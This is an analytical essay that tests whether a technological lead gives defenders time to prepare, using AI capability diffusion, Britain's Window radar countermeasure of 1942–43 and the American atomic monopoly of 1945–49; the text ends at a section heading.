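# Does a Technological Lead Buy Time for Defence?

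## The claim that being ahead buys time

A technological lead is the time between one actor first having a capability and hostile actors having it too. The leader may be a state, an agency or a company. Leads end through diffusion, the spread of capabilities as rivals rediscover what the leader knows, copy it, steal it or read about it. Many people who forecast or plan for artificial intelligence assume that the leader and the society around it can use this time to put defences in place before hostile actors catch up. That assumption can be tested against nine episodes between 1942 and 2026, from British radar countermeasures to software flaws that an AI model found.

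An early version of the argument starts from the falling cost of training AI models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets more people afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and lets the biggest spenders afford a higher level than before, which it calls the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and everyone else gets them later. According to the paper, how well society can limit the harm depends on the time between discovery and the spread to malicious actors.

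By 2026 companies and governments were acting on this reasoning. In April the AI developer Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave the model to organisations that maintain critical software because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, this gives their defenders "a head start". President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme with a similar sequence. Developers would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, who would then get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The lead may be short. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that, by most assessments, China either already matches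 the new models' hacking abilities or will do so in slightly less than a year.

### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner named the idea in 2025 while disagreeing with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking AI chips, guarding the weights of advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and building in safeguards against malicious use. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepted their account of the danger but thought these measures would fail as a lasting solution.

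Toner bases this on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and there are few of these to watch because they need enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target covers every system that can do some particular thing, such as help a novice hack the power grid. As the cost of reaching that capability falls, the policy has to cover smaller and smaller actors. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under scrutiny. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, so restrictions can delay it for a while, but they have to become more and more intrusive.

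The delay between frontier models and widely available ones provides an adaptation buffer, during which people know what hostile actors will soon be able to do and can put defences in place. Many of those defences need no AI. Toner's examples include helping infrastructure operators to rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Delaying a capability's wide availability lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts before anyone has it. Toner thought that models able to help novices create known pathogens could already be clearly forecast in early 2025.

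Toner warns that the buffer may not be long enough. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might prove extremely hard to reform. Toner does not "particularly like our chances" if several threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the same idea to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI calls their lag behind closed models "a preparation time" for cyber defenders and estimates it at four to seven months. Barry's measurement of a newer open model, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, falls in the same range. This period ends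 permanently once the weights are published, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. AISI's phrase doesn't separate the time defenders have from the time they need, and that difference matters for the test. From here on, "lead" means the time they have and "preparation time" means the time they need.

### What has to fit inside the lead

Defence covers more than blocking an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Controls on developers act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the last three.

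Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails, which trick employees into giving away access, in order to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets and sell them to a foreign state. The company can try to avoid the attack by making its staff's names and contact details hard to find. It can defend against the emails that still arrive by training employees, flagging suspicious messages and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also remedy a successful theft, for instance by having kept some false documents on its servers, which make the stolen material worth less to the buyer.

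Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle: identify and assess the risk, identify and assess possible responses, then implement the responses and measure how well they work. Each step takes time, and this yields the condition under test. A lead protects people only if the time to recognise the danger, the time to build a defence and the time to get the defence into use add up to less than the lead:

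$$T_{\text{recognise}} + T_{\text{build}} + T_{\text{adopt}} < L$$

A lead can be too short even when the engineering goes well. Suppose a company's AI model can break into a controller that 1,000 water utilities use to run their pumps, and criminals will have an equally good model in 12 months. The company takes two months to notice what its model can do, and the controller's manufacturer takes another month to write a software update that closes the hole. Utilities have to stop and test their pumps to install the update, and only 50 manage that each month, so installation takes 20 months. Preparation therefore takes 23 months, but the lead is only 12. When the criminals catch up, nine months of installation have protected 450 utilities, and the other 550 are still open to attack.

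Follow-through is the share of the needed defence that is in use when the lead ends, in this case 45%. It would have been 50% if the manufacturer had written the update overnight, and 90% if the utilities had installed the update twice as fast. How much protection 45% gives depends on the attacker. An extortionist who will take money from anyone can choose among the 550 without the update, but a saboteur's one target city may be protected.

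Adoption may be the slow part in real life too. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), market incentives alone cannot ensure that even leading firms adopt AI defences in time, although these firms have strong reasons to protect themselves. Hospitals and water utilities have less money and fewer specialists. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that early access to a model does little for such organisations until somebody decides who needs help first, turns the model into suitable tools and sends people to install them.

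Their cautionary example is China's response to Covid-19. China stamped out the virus within its borders and gained about two years, but it used the time poorly. Its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and too few vulnerable elderly people took them. When the "zero Covid" policy ended, a wave of deaths followed. The comparison is loose, since a virus, unlike an attacker, does not deliberately look for the weakest target.

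Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the condition in terms of probability. A laboratory gives a model to selected defenders and schedules public release for a time τ later. The head start is real only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. Let defenders finish at a rate μ per year, so that they take 1/μ years on average, and let adversaries succeed at a rate λ. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, then

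$$\Pr(\text{defenders finish in time}) = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The fraction in front is the defenders' chance of winning the race if public release never comes, and the bracket accounts for the deadline. Commey works through a case in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4) and the window is one year. The defenders succeed with a probability of about 11%. An unlimited window would barely raise that, to one in nine, because adversaries usually arrive long before the year is up. Most of the nominal one-year head start therefore gives defenders no advantage.

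The model assumes constant rates for simplicity, which in this example overstates the defenders' odds. Under that assumption, a deployment that takes two years on average has some chance of finishing in its first months. If deployment took a fixed two years, the chance of finishing inside a one-year window would be zero. The model also describes a single representative deployment, whereas the water example has a thousand.

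Commey also argues that the people who need to prepare may not share in the lead. Withholding a model delays those who have no other way to get the same capability. A well-funded state may steal the weights or build its own version, while a volunteer who maintains free software can do neither. Restriction then delays the defender longer than the attacker. Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything, because open release also helps casual criminals who could not otherwise get the capability.

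The prospects of meeting this condition for software in 2026 looked poor from the start, even to Anthropic, the leader. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years" and that AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months.

The condition may be too strict. The performance effect implies that the leader still has better models after its old ones have spread, and Pilz and colleagues suggest using the better models to find flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. Defence would then never need to be complete, as long as it stayed ahead of attack. Toner accepts this as one part of a strategy that works in some cases. But it would not protect a utility that has not installed last year's update, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that it would work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

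Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that defenders need much of a lead. Tools that search software for flaws far faster than people can are a mainstay of defence, and they have been free to everyone for years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, citing teenagers who brought down leading shopping sites. But they expect restrictions on AI to gain a few months at most, and would rather governments spent money on resilience. They think governments have been slow to do so because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a handful of companies on its own.

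### Protecting others and making one's own technology safe

People who value a lead in AI often also think that a developer well ahead of its competitors could slow down and use the time to make its own systems safe, for example by checking that they stay under human control. Toner sets this safety problem aside. Adaptation buffers concern misuse, which societies have long experience with, and Toner is "much less sanguine" that adaptation will help against machines more capable than people.

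These uses of a lead can succeed or fail separately, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. Protecting others depends on thousands of organisations that the leader does not command. Safety work on the leader's own technology happens mostly inside one organisation, so adoption should be quick if management wants it. But this work can shrink the lead. Pilz and colleagues note that other developers could narrow the gap if frontier developers put safety ahead of capability. The relevant rival also differs, because a careless competitor can end this kind of lead without hostile intent.

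### Terms from computing

Several of the episodes involve software or encryption. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working method of attacking through it, and a patch is an update that removes it. According to SC Magazine's *Zero Day*, a zero-day can be either a vulnerability unknown to the software's developer or an attack that comes before the developer has had the chance to patch. An intelligence agency that keeps a zero-day to itself holds a lead, in the sense used above, until someone else finds or steals the flaw.

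A cipher scrambles a message so that outsiders cannot read it, using a secret value called a key. The cipher itself can be public, and often is, as long as the key stays secret and there are too many possible keys to try them all. With older ciphers, the sender and receiver need the same key and have to share it safely beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that need by giving each person a linked pair of keys, one published and one private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. This lets a customer's browser send a card number to a shop it has never dealt with. The protection depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, and it fails if someone finds a fast way to solve them.

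### What each case has to establish

Five facts decide whether a lead did what the assumption predicts.

1. How long the lead lasted. The end is often uncertain, because hostile actors seldom announce that they have caught up.
2. What the leader knew at the time about the danger and about how soon others would have the capability. Hindsight does not count.
3. What the leader did with the time, which includes using the capability for attack, keeping it secret and doing nothing.
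4. The follow-through when the lead ended. A finished design that nobody has installed counts for nothing here.
5. The outcome once others had the capability. A quiet ending is weak evidence for the defences, since it may only mean that nobody attacked.

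## Britain holds back its radar countermeasure, 1942–1943

Window was the British codename for strips of metallised paper that bomber crews dropped to confuse German radar. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength returns a strong echo for its size, because the radio wave sets up a current in the metal that sends out a wave of its own. On a radar screen, a bundle of strips drifting down together looks much like an aircraft. Enough bundles fill the screen with false echoes and hide the real ones.

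The main target was the Würzburg, a German ground radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns and searchlights and also guided night fighters. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the method dates from late 1941, and strips an eighth of an inch wide and ten inches long worked best. O'Dell explains in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that strips of about 27 cm would degrade both the Würzburg and the night fighters' own Lichtenstein radar, because the two used similar wavelengths (53.5 cm and 61 cm).

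German night defence was especially vulnerable to radar countermeasures because it dealt with bombers one at a time. The Luftwaffe had divided the approaches to Germany into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box, one Würzburg radar tracked a bomber while another guided a fighter to within sight of it. The system broke down if the operators could not tell which echo was the bomber.

But the strips would fall on German soil, where anyone could pick them up, measure them and make more. Britain could protect the secret only by leaving Window unused while it made its own radar harder to jam. In the meantime, it lost bombers and crews that Window would have saved. A leader that holds back a capability to prepare its defences gives up whatever the capability would have achieved during the delay, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

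### Sixteen months of argument

The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942 and then changed their minds. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), traces the reversal to Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (the physicist Frederick Lindemann). Cherwell observed that Window's strips would disturb the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. If German bombers dropped them over England, British night fighters might lose their targets.

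In his February 1935 paper proposing Britain's radar network, Robert Watson-Watt had already indicated how to counter radar if an enemy used it too, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003).

Window was already common gossip in the Royal Air Force when the Chiefs decided to keep it secret, and soon afterwards it inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials spread a rumour that the trials had failed. On 24 October 1942 the Air Staff's scientific intelligence branch, under R. V. Jones, reported that it was "certain" the Germans understood the principle. Jones later helped to plan Window's use, according to the Purbeck Radar Trust. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought the report settled the matter and that Bomber Command should have Window at once.

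Tizard was absent from the meeting that Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, called on 4 November. Sir Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, argued for delay. Sir Arthur Harris, whose bombers stood to gain from Window, sent a deputy, Robert Saundby. Saundby did not press for it and suggested that sending 300 or more bombers an hour over a target was already disrupting the German defences. Those present put off the decision. Harris wrote after the war that by 1942 he had been certain it was time to take the risk, and Webster and Frankland find his earlier silence hard to explain.

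The British did not yet know everything Window could do. They identified the Lichtenstein's wavelength only in December 1942, when a Wellington bomber flew as bait near Frankfurt and its crew radioed home details of the signals while a night fighter closed in. A German crew defected to Scotland with a complete set in May 1943, and the British examined it and confirmed that Window would jam it.

Night fighters accounted for 70% of the bombers that the enemy shot down, and radar guided about half of those fighters. By the end of March 1943 the Air Staff had estimated that Window would save 35% of the aircraft then being shot down, equal to 1.7% of all sorties. Webster and Frankland call this optimistic, since it assumed that radar-guided defences would achieve nothing once Window was in use. Germany, meanwhile, had little left to retaliate with. The Air Ministry thought that Germany could sustain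 raids by only 20 to 25 long-range bombers, and in June it cut the estimate to between 10 and 15.

Harris himself attended the next conference, on 2 April. Factories were making too little Window, and in the wrong size, and an automatic launcher was 18 months away. Until then a member of each crew would have to throw the bundles out by hand. The conference recommended using Window from 1 May anyway. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed it again, until after the invasion of Sicily, so that the Germans could not use it against the landings.

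Churchill ended the argument on 15 July. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, feared another strain on people who had endured the bombing of 1940 and 1941, and wanted to take the question to the War Cabinet. Portal answered that the German bomber force was weak, badly trained and fully extended. Churchill said that the matter was too technical for the Cabinet and that he would take responsibility himself. Bomber Command could use Window from 23 July.

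### How far British radar had improved

Britain protected itself mainly by moving its radars to shorter wavelengths. The airborne radars of 1940 worked at 1.5 metres, and by 1942 newer sets worked at 10 centimetres, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society. For an aerial of a given size, a shorter wavelength makes a narrower beam, which better separates an aircraft from its surroundings. Strips that matched the old sets would also be far too long for the new ones. O'Dell adds that Britain had developed modifications to limit Window's effect on its radars before Churchill gave permission.

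It is harder to credit the delay with this progress, because the 10-centimetre sets already existed in 1942 and better discrimination was worth having whether or not the Germans dropped foil. The extra months could, however, allow wider installation of the sets.

Britain also guarded short-wave radar much less closely than its paper strips. From January 1943 its bombers flew over Germany with H2S, a navigation radar that worked at 10 centimetres. The Germans soon recovered a set from a Stirling that came down near Rotterdam, and its quality shocked German engineers, who had barely begun work on such radars. They could now measure the wavelength British research had reached. Bomber Command accepted the risk of capture because H2S helped crews find their targets.

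### Hamburg

On the night of 24–25 July 1943 Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg. They dropped 92 million strips, which produced as many echoes as 11,000 bombers would have. British listeners heard German controllers panic, and bomber crews saw searchlights wave aimlessly. 1.5% of the bombers failed to return, compared with 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg a year earlier in similar weather.

That comparison overstates Window's effect, because losses in 1943 had not generally been so high. Bomber Command lost 4.7% of the aircraft it sent out in the Battle of the Ruhr (March to July 1943), though the rate on major raids reached 5.4% in June, according to the official history of Canada's air force. O'Dell, drawing on RAF studies, treats losses above 5% over three months as unacceptable.

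| Raid or period | Bombers missing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March–July 1943 | 4.7% | Webster and Frankland |
| Hamburg, first raid with Window | 1.5% | O'Dell |
| Hamburg, second raid | 2.2% | O'Dell |
| Hamburg, third raid | 3.6% | O'Dell |
| Hamburg, fourth raid | 4.1% | O'Dell |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July–18 November 1943 | 4.1% | Webster and Frankland |
| Raids on Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% | O'Dell |

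Window gave its greatest protection for little more than a week. German controllers stopped steering each fighter to a single bomber. They realised that the cloud of strips showed where the whole bomber stream was going, so they broadcast a running commentary on the stream's course, and fighters joined it and hunted by eye. On 17–18 August, less than four weeks after the first Hamburg raid, fighters using this method in large numbers shot down 7% of the force attacking the rocket station at Peenemünde. By early 1944 most German night fighters carried a new radar, the SN-2, which used frequencies that Window did not affect.

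Window still had some value because it continued to degrade the radars that directed guns and searchlights. The share of bombers that came home damaged fell from 11.5% in the Ruhr campaign to 6.6% in the following four months. Webster and Frankland think losses would have gone on rising without Window. They also note that many later targets had weaker gun defences than the Ruhr, which accounts for part of the fall in damage.

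According to the Government of Canada, the same Bomber Command raids killed 9,100 civilians in June 1943 and 45,000 in July. British estimates of the losses caused by the delay included only aircraft and crews.

### What Germany did with the same secret

Germany had known about the method all along. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that Germany called its own version Düppel and, like Britain, held the strips back for fear of showing the other side that the method worked. Britain's lead was therefore close to zero, but by holding back it could still delay German use.

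Germany therefore had a long time to prepare for an attack it could foresee. *Düppel considerations* summarises a German timetable from about December 1943, which records a conference of professors on the threat in January 1942. In October 1942 a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action. In January 1943 a test station reported on the jamming and pointed to a remedy that used the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it moves towards or away from the radar. A radar that can detect this change can tell a fast-moving aircraft from a drifting strip, which hardly moves.

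None of this protected Hamburg, as the station demonstrated a Doppler attachment for the Würzburg on 10 August 1943, 17 days after the raid. O'Dell blames Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, who was so alarmed by the test results in 1942 that he forbade further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. The timetable shows that some countermeasure work continued, so the ban was either incomplete or poorly enforced. Germany had at least 18 months' notice but did almost nothing to follow it up. It then re-equipped most of its night fighters within about six months of the first raid, which suggests that it had had enough time to prepare but had worked without urgency.

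By February 1944 German bombers were dropping Düppel over London, in strips 80 centimetres long, about right for Britain's older radars. The bomber corps, which monitored radio traffic, reported that British controllers were confused and that night fighters had chased one another several times, but that anti-aircraft fire remained well aimed. Attackers tend to overrate their success, and Webster and Frankland conclude that the Germans made little effective use of Düppel against England or in the Mediterranean. But the report suggests that British preparation was still incomplete seven months after Hamburg and almost two years after the Chiefs of Staff had first worried about it. The gaps did limited harm because there were so few German bombers.

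### The price of waiting

Two British estimates of the losses caused by the delay cover only its last three and a half months. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943, Bomber Command lost 858 aircraft, while the Germans lost 27 bombers. Portal estimated that Window would have saved 230 British bombers and their crews in that period, and 16 German bombers. The Chiefs of Staff put the British figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. With five men in a Wellington and seven in most heavy bombers, 286 crews come to between 1,400 and 2,000 men.

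These numbers are probably too high. The Chiefs' figure is exactly a third of 858, so they assumed that Window would have prevented one loss in three throughout. They also assumed a start on 1 April, although the factories were then making strips of the wrong size. The loss rate on major raids fell by about an eighth in the four months after Window came into use. An eighth of the April–July losses would be roughly 110 bombers. The comparison is crude because the later raids often flew deeper into Germany and the defences were growing stronger, but it gives some idea of how much too high the official estimates may be.

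Had Britain used Window earlier, the Germans would also have recovered earlier. Josef Kammhuber, who had commanded the German night fighters, said after the war that the British had chosen exactly the right moment, according to Weapons and Warfare. He thought that if Window had appeared sooner, German industry could probably have produced large numbers of radars resistant to it, but by July 1943 other work, including the V-2 rocket, had taken up nearly all of industry's capacity. This is a second-hand recollection, and the SN-2's rapid spread counts against it. But Window could surprise the Germans only once, and Bomber Command had far more aircraft to protect in July 1943 than in April 1942.

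This is a better argument for delay than the one that prevailed at the time. Webster and Frankland write that the British held back mainly because they feared German bombers, though the two historians wonder whether Harris had preferred to wait for the spring of 1943. Even that reason no longer applied once the Ruhr campaign began in March.

Britain had a reasonable case for a short delay in 1942, while it tested the strips against its own radars and adapted those radars. The case was weak after October, by which time British intelligence had concluded that the Germans understood the method, and by April 1943 the delay was a mistake. Even if Window had saved only 110 British bombers that spring, that would have outweighed giving a somewhat easier passage to a German force that could send about a dozen aircraft over Britain on an ordinary night.

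## The American nuclear monopoly and the safeguards that followed

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test, on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet Union's, on 29 August 1949. Its leaders knew from the start that the monopoly would end. In April 1945, Secretary of War Stimson told Truman that no other nation could reach the same position for some years, but that the United States almost certainly could not stay there alone (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

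Britain could protect itself against Window by changing the wavelength of its radars, but nobody had a comparable answer to an atomic bomb. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Two months before Hiroshima, they warned in *The Franck Report* that science could not promise efficient protection against nuclear weapons. They thought protection had to come from an agreement between states or, failing that, from scattering America's industry and city-dwellers so widely that no attack could cripple the country.

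The best chance of prevention lay in the bomb's fissile materials, the uranium-235 or plutonium needed for its core. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate. Reactors produce plutonium, which a chemical plant must then extract from the used fuel. Ord (2022) attributes 80% of the Manhattan Project's cost to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made these materials, and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A rival with all of the knowledge developed at Los Alamos would still have to build plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford.

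### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Chicago scientists thought that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. In the same months, General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, told a committee of senior officials that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. In the autumn, Patterson told Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that the best-qualified experts estimated four to twenty years.

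The table gives the main forecasts as calendar years. Most come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the CIA's come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists | June 1945 | 1948–1949 | Franck and colleagues |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | Gordin |
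| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–1965 | Gordin |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | Gordin |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | Steury |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | Gordin |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 | Steury |

People with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves knew how much industry the project had required and that the United States and its allies had quietly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. He had also asked American industrialists about Soviet factories. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, found a record of a call in which an official of DuPont, the company that built Hanford, told him that the Soviets could not finish such a plant in their lifetimes. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets would need at least a decade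 even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints.

Groves was right about the obstacles. Gordin thinks the uranium shortage and the ruin of heavy industry slowed the Soviets most. But Groves had judged what a poor country could do under normal conditions, and Stalin could take labour, ore and factories from his own population and from occupied Europe.

The CIA had better evidence than Groves and still did badly. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. American factories made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no known use except in making uranium metal, and the amount implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noted that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors,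 but dismissed the idea because prewar geological surveys showed too little ore to feed them. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

As Steury observes, the estimates became more precise and less accurate over time. In a July 1948 memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA Director Hillenkoetter saw a remote possibility of a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 but considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The CIA repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test and, according to Burr's (2009) edited collection of declassified records, again on 20 September, three weeks after it. Planners who relied on that date would have expected the American lead to last eight years, but it lasted four.

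### What espionage contributed

By the time the monopoly began, Soviet agents had taken much of the secret. Ord cites one Soviet estimate of 10,000 typewritten pages in all. Some of the most valuable information arrived in March 1943, when the Soviets learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that it would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Their own physicists had considered only reactors that mixed uranium evenly with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, and had concluded that these would need uranium enriched in uranium-235. Once they knew that the Americans and British thought natural uranium would work, they almost immediately found the better design, which spaces lumps of uranium in a lattice. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb.

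Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. Without it they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected. The CIA's predicted date would still have been about two years too late, so espionage explains only part of the agency's mistake.

The Soviets also gained information without spying. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, so they no longer risked spending a fortune on something impossible, and they expanded their programme at once. Groves published an official history, the Smyth Report, within days of Nagasaki to set out which facts scientists could discuss. The first printing mentioned reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor, but the second printing left that sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion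 that the problem was important.

Ord suspects that AI developers will keep secrets no better than Los Alamos did. Even with equally tight security, Ord expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years, which would leave the leading developer little time for safety work it had put off.

### The attempt at international control

The Truman administration spent much of the first year and a half of its lead on a plan that would have ended the monopoly by agreement. In March 1946 the State Department published the first version, named the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials who oversaw it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, was its main author.

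The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making fissile material. Governments could run only harmless nuclear activities, under licence. According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium for the first bombs, the report considered inspection a poor basis for control. An inspector at a national enrichment plant has to work out whether its owner is secretly making bombs, but if no state may have such a plant, finding one is enough to prove a violation.

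Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the Authority would also have spread the plants it owned among many countries, so that no state would have a decisive advantage if the system broke down. However, the scheme allowed governments to hold "denatured" fuel, which its designers wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which no great power could veto in the Security Council. His version also began with a survey of Soviet uranium and left the surrender of American bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have quit partway through after giving up little.

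Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and discuss enforcement later. Neither government changed its position. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

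Oppenheimer blamed American diplomacy as well as Soviet obstruction for the Baruch Plan's failure, because Washington had never taken the matter up directly with the Soviet leadership. Documents from Stalin's files partly support this view. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that in November 1946 Stalin agreed to propose permanent international inspection if it came under the Security Council, where he had a veto. But he had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and the concession was probably meant to make the Soviet position look better. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Gentler American wording would hardly have changed Stalin's mind. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several causes of failure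 and would have failed even without some of them.

Congress meanwhile relied on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, treated almost all information about making bombs or fissile material as secret from the moment it came into existence, and allowed the death penalty for the worst leaks. By then Fuchs's description of the bomb had been in Moscow for most of a year. The Act did keep secrets from Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, but the British developed their own weapon and tested it in October 1952.

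### What was ready in August 1949

The defences that the Chicago scientists had asked for hardly existed when the lead ended. Nobody had dispersed the cities. In 1947 the Air Force planned a chain of 411 radar stations, but Congress did not fund it. Congress authorised a smaller permanent network in March 1949, but construction had not started by August, and the country relied on an incomplete set of radars left over from the war. In 1948 an official study recommended a permanent civil defence agency. Truman decided against creating the agency the following March and left civil defence to a planning board.

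The exception was a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, wanted it to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and in September 1947 General Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, gave the job to the air force. An explosion in the open air throws radioactive dust high into the atmosphere, and the wind carries it for thousands of miles. Weather aircraft could therefore collect the dust on paper filters without going near Soviet territory.

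A provisional network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the first Soviet atomic test. On 3 September a converted B-29 bomber flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactivity on its filters. The network had already raised 111 false alarms, mostly from natural events such as earthquakes. This time further flights, British aircraft and rainwater that the Navy had collected in Alaska and Washington supported the finding. Chemists worked out that the material came from a plutonium bomb and was less than a month old. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which astonished the Soviet leaders, who had hoped to keep it secret.

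Building the network took about a year and a half. If the air force had waited until two years before the CIA's most probable date, it would have started in 1951 and missed the test. The project succeeded because its sponsors prepared for an early bomb despite an official forecast that implied they had time. The network could not stop a bomber, but it shortened the time needed to recognise the danger, which Bernardi and colleagues list as the first step. Within seven months it had contributed to NSC 68, a government report that called for a huge increase in military spending.

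The United States arguably did have a defence in its own bombs. It had fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, and Soviet leaders knew that an attack would bring retaliation. This threat may well have mattered more than radar or shelters would have. But the Chicago scientists had warned that a large stockpile might tempt a frightened enemy to strike first, and the bombs could not limit the damage if deterrence failed.

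The lead also ended more gradually than the date of the test suggests. Gordin points out that forecasters seldom specified whether they meant a first explosion, a stockpile or a way to deliver bombs to America. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. By then the permanent radar network was largely working. Truman had created a federal civil defence agency in December 1950, six months after the Korean War began. If the lead is measured until the Soviets had a usable arsenal, it lasted about eight years, and much of the preparation took place in the second half.

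That extra time did not prevent all harm. Burr writes that the test emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, a danger nobody had thought a radar fence should guard against.

### From sharing reactors to inspecting them

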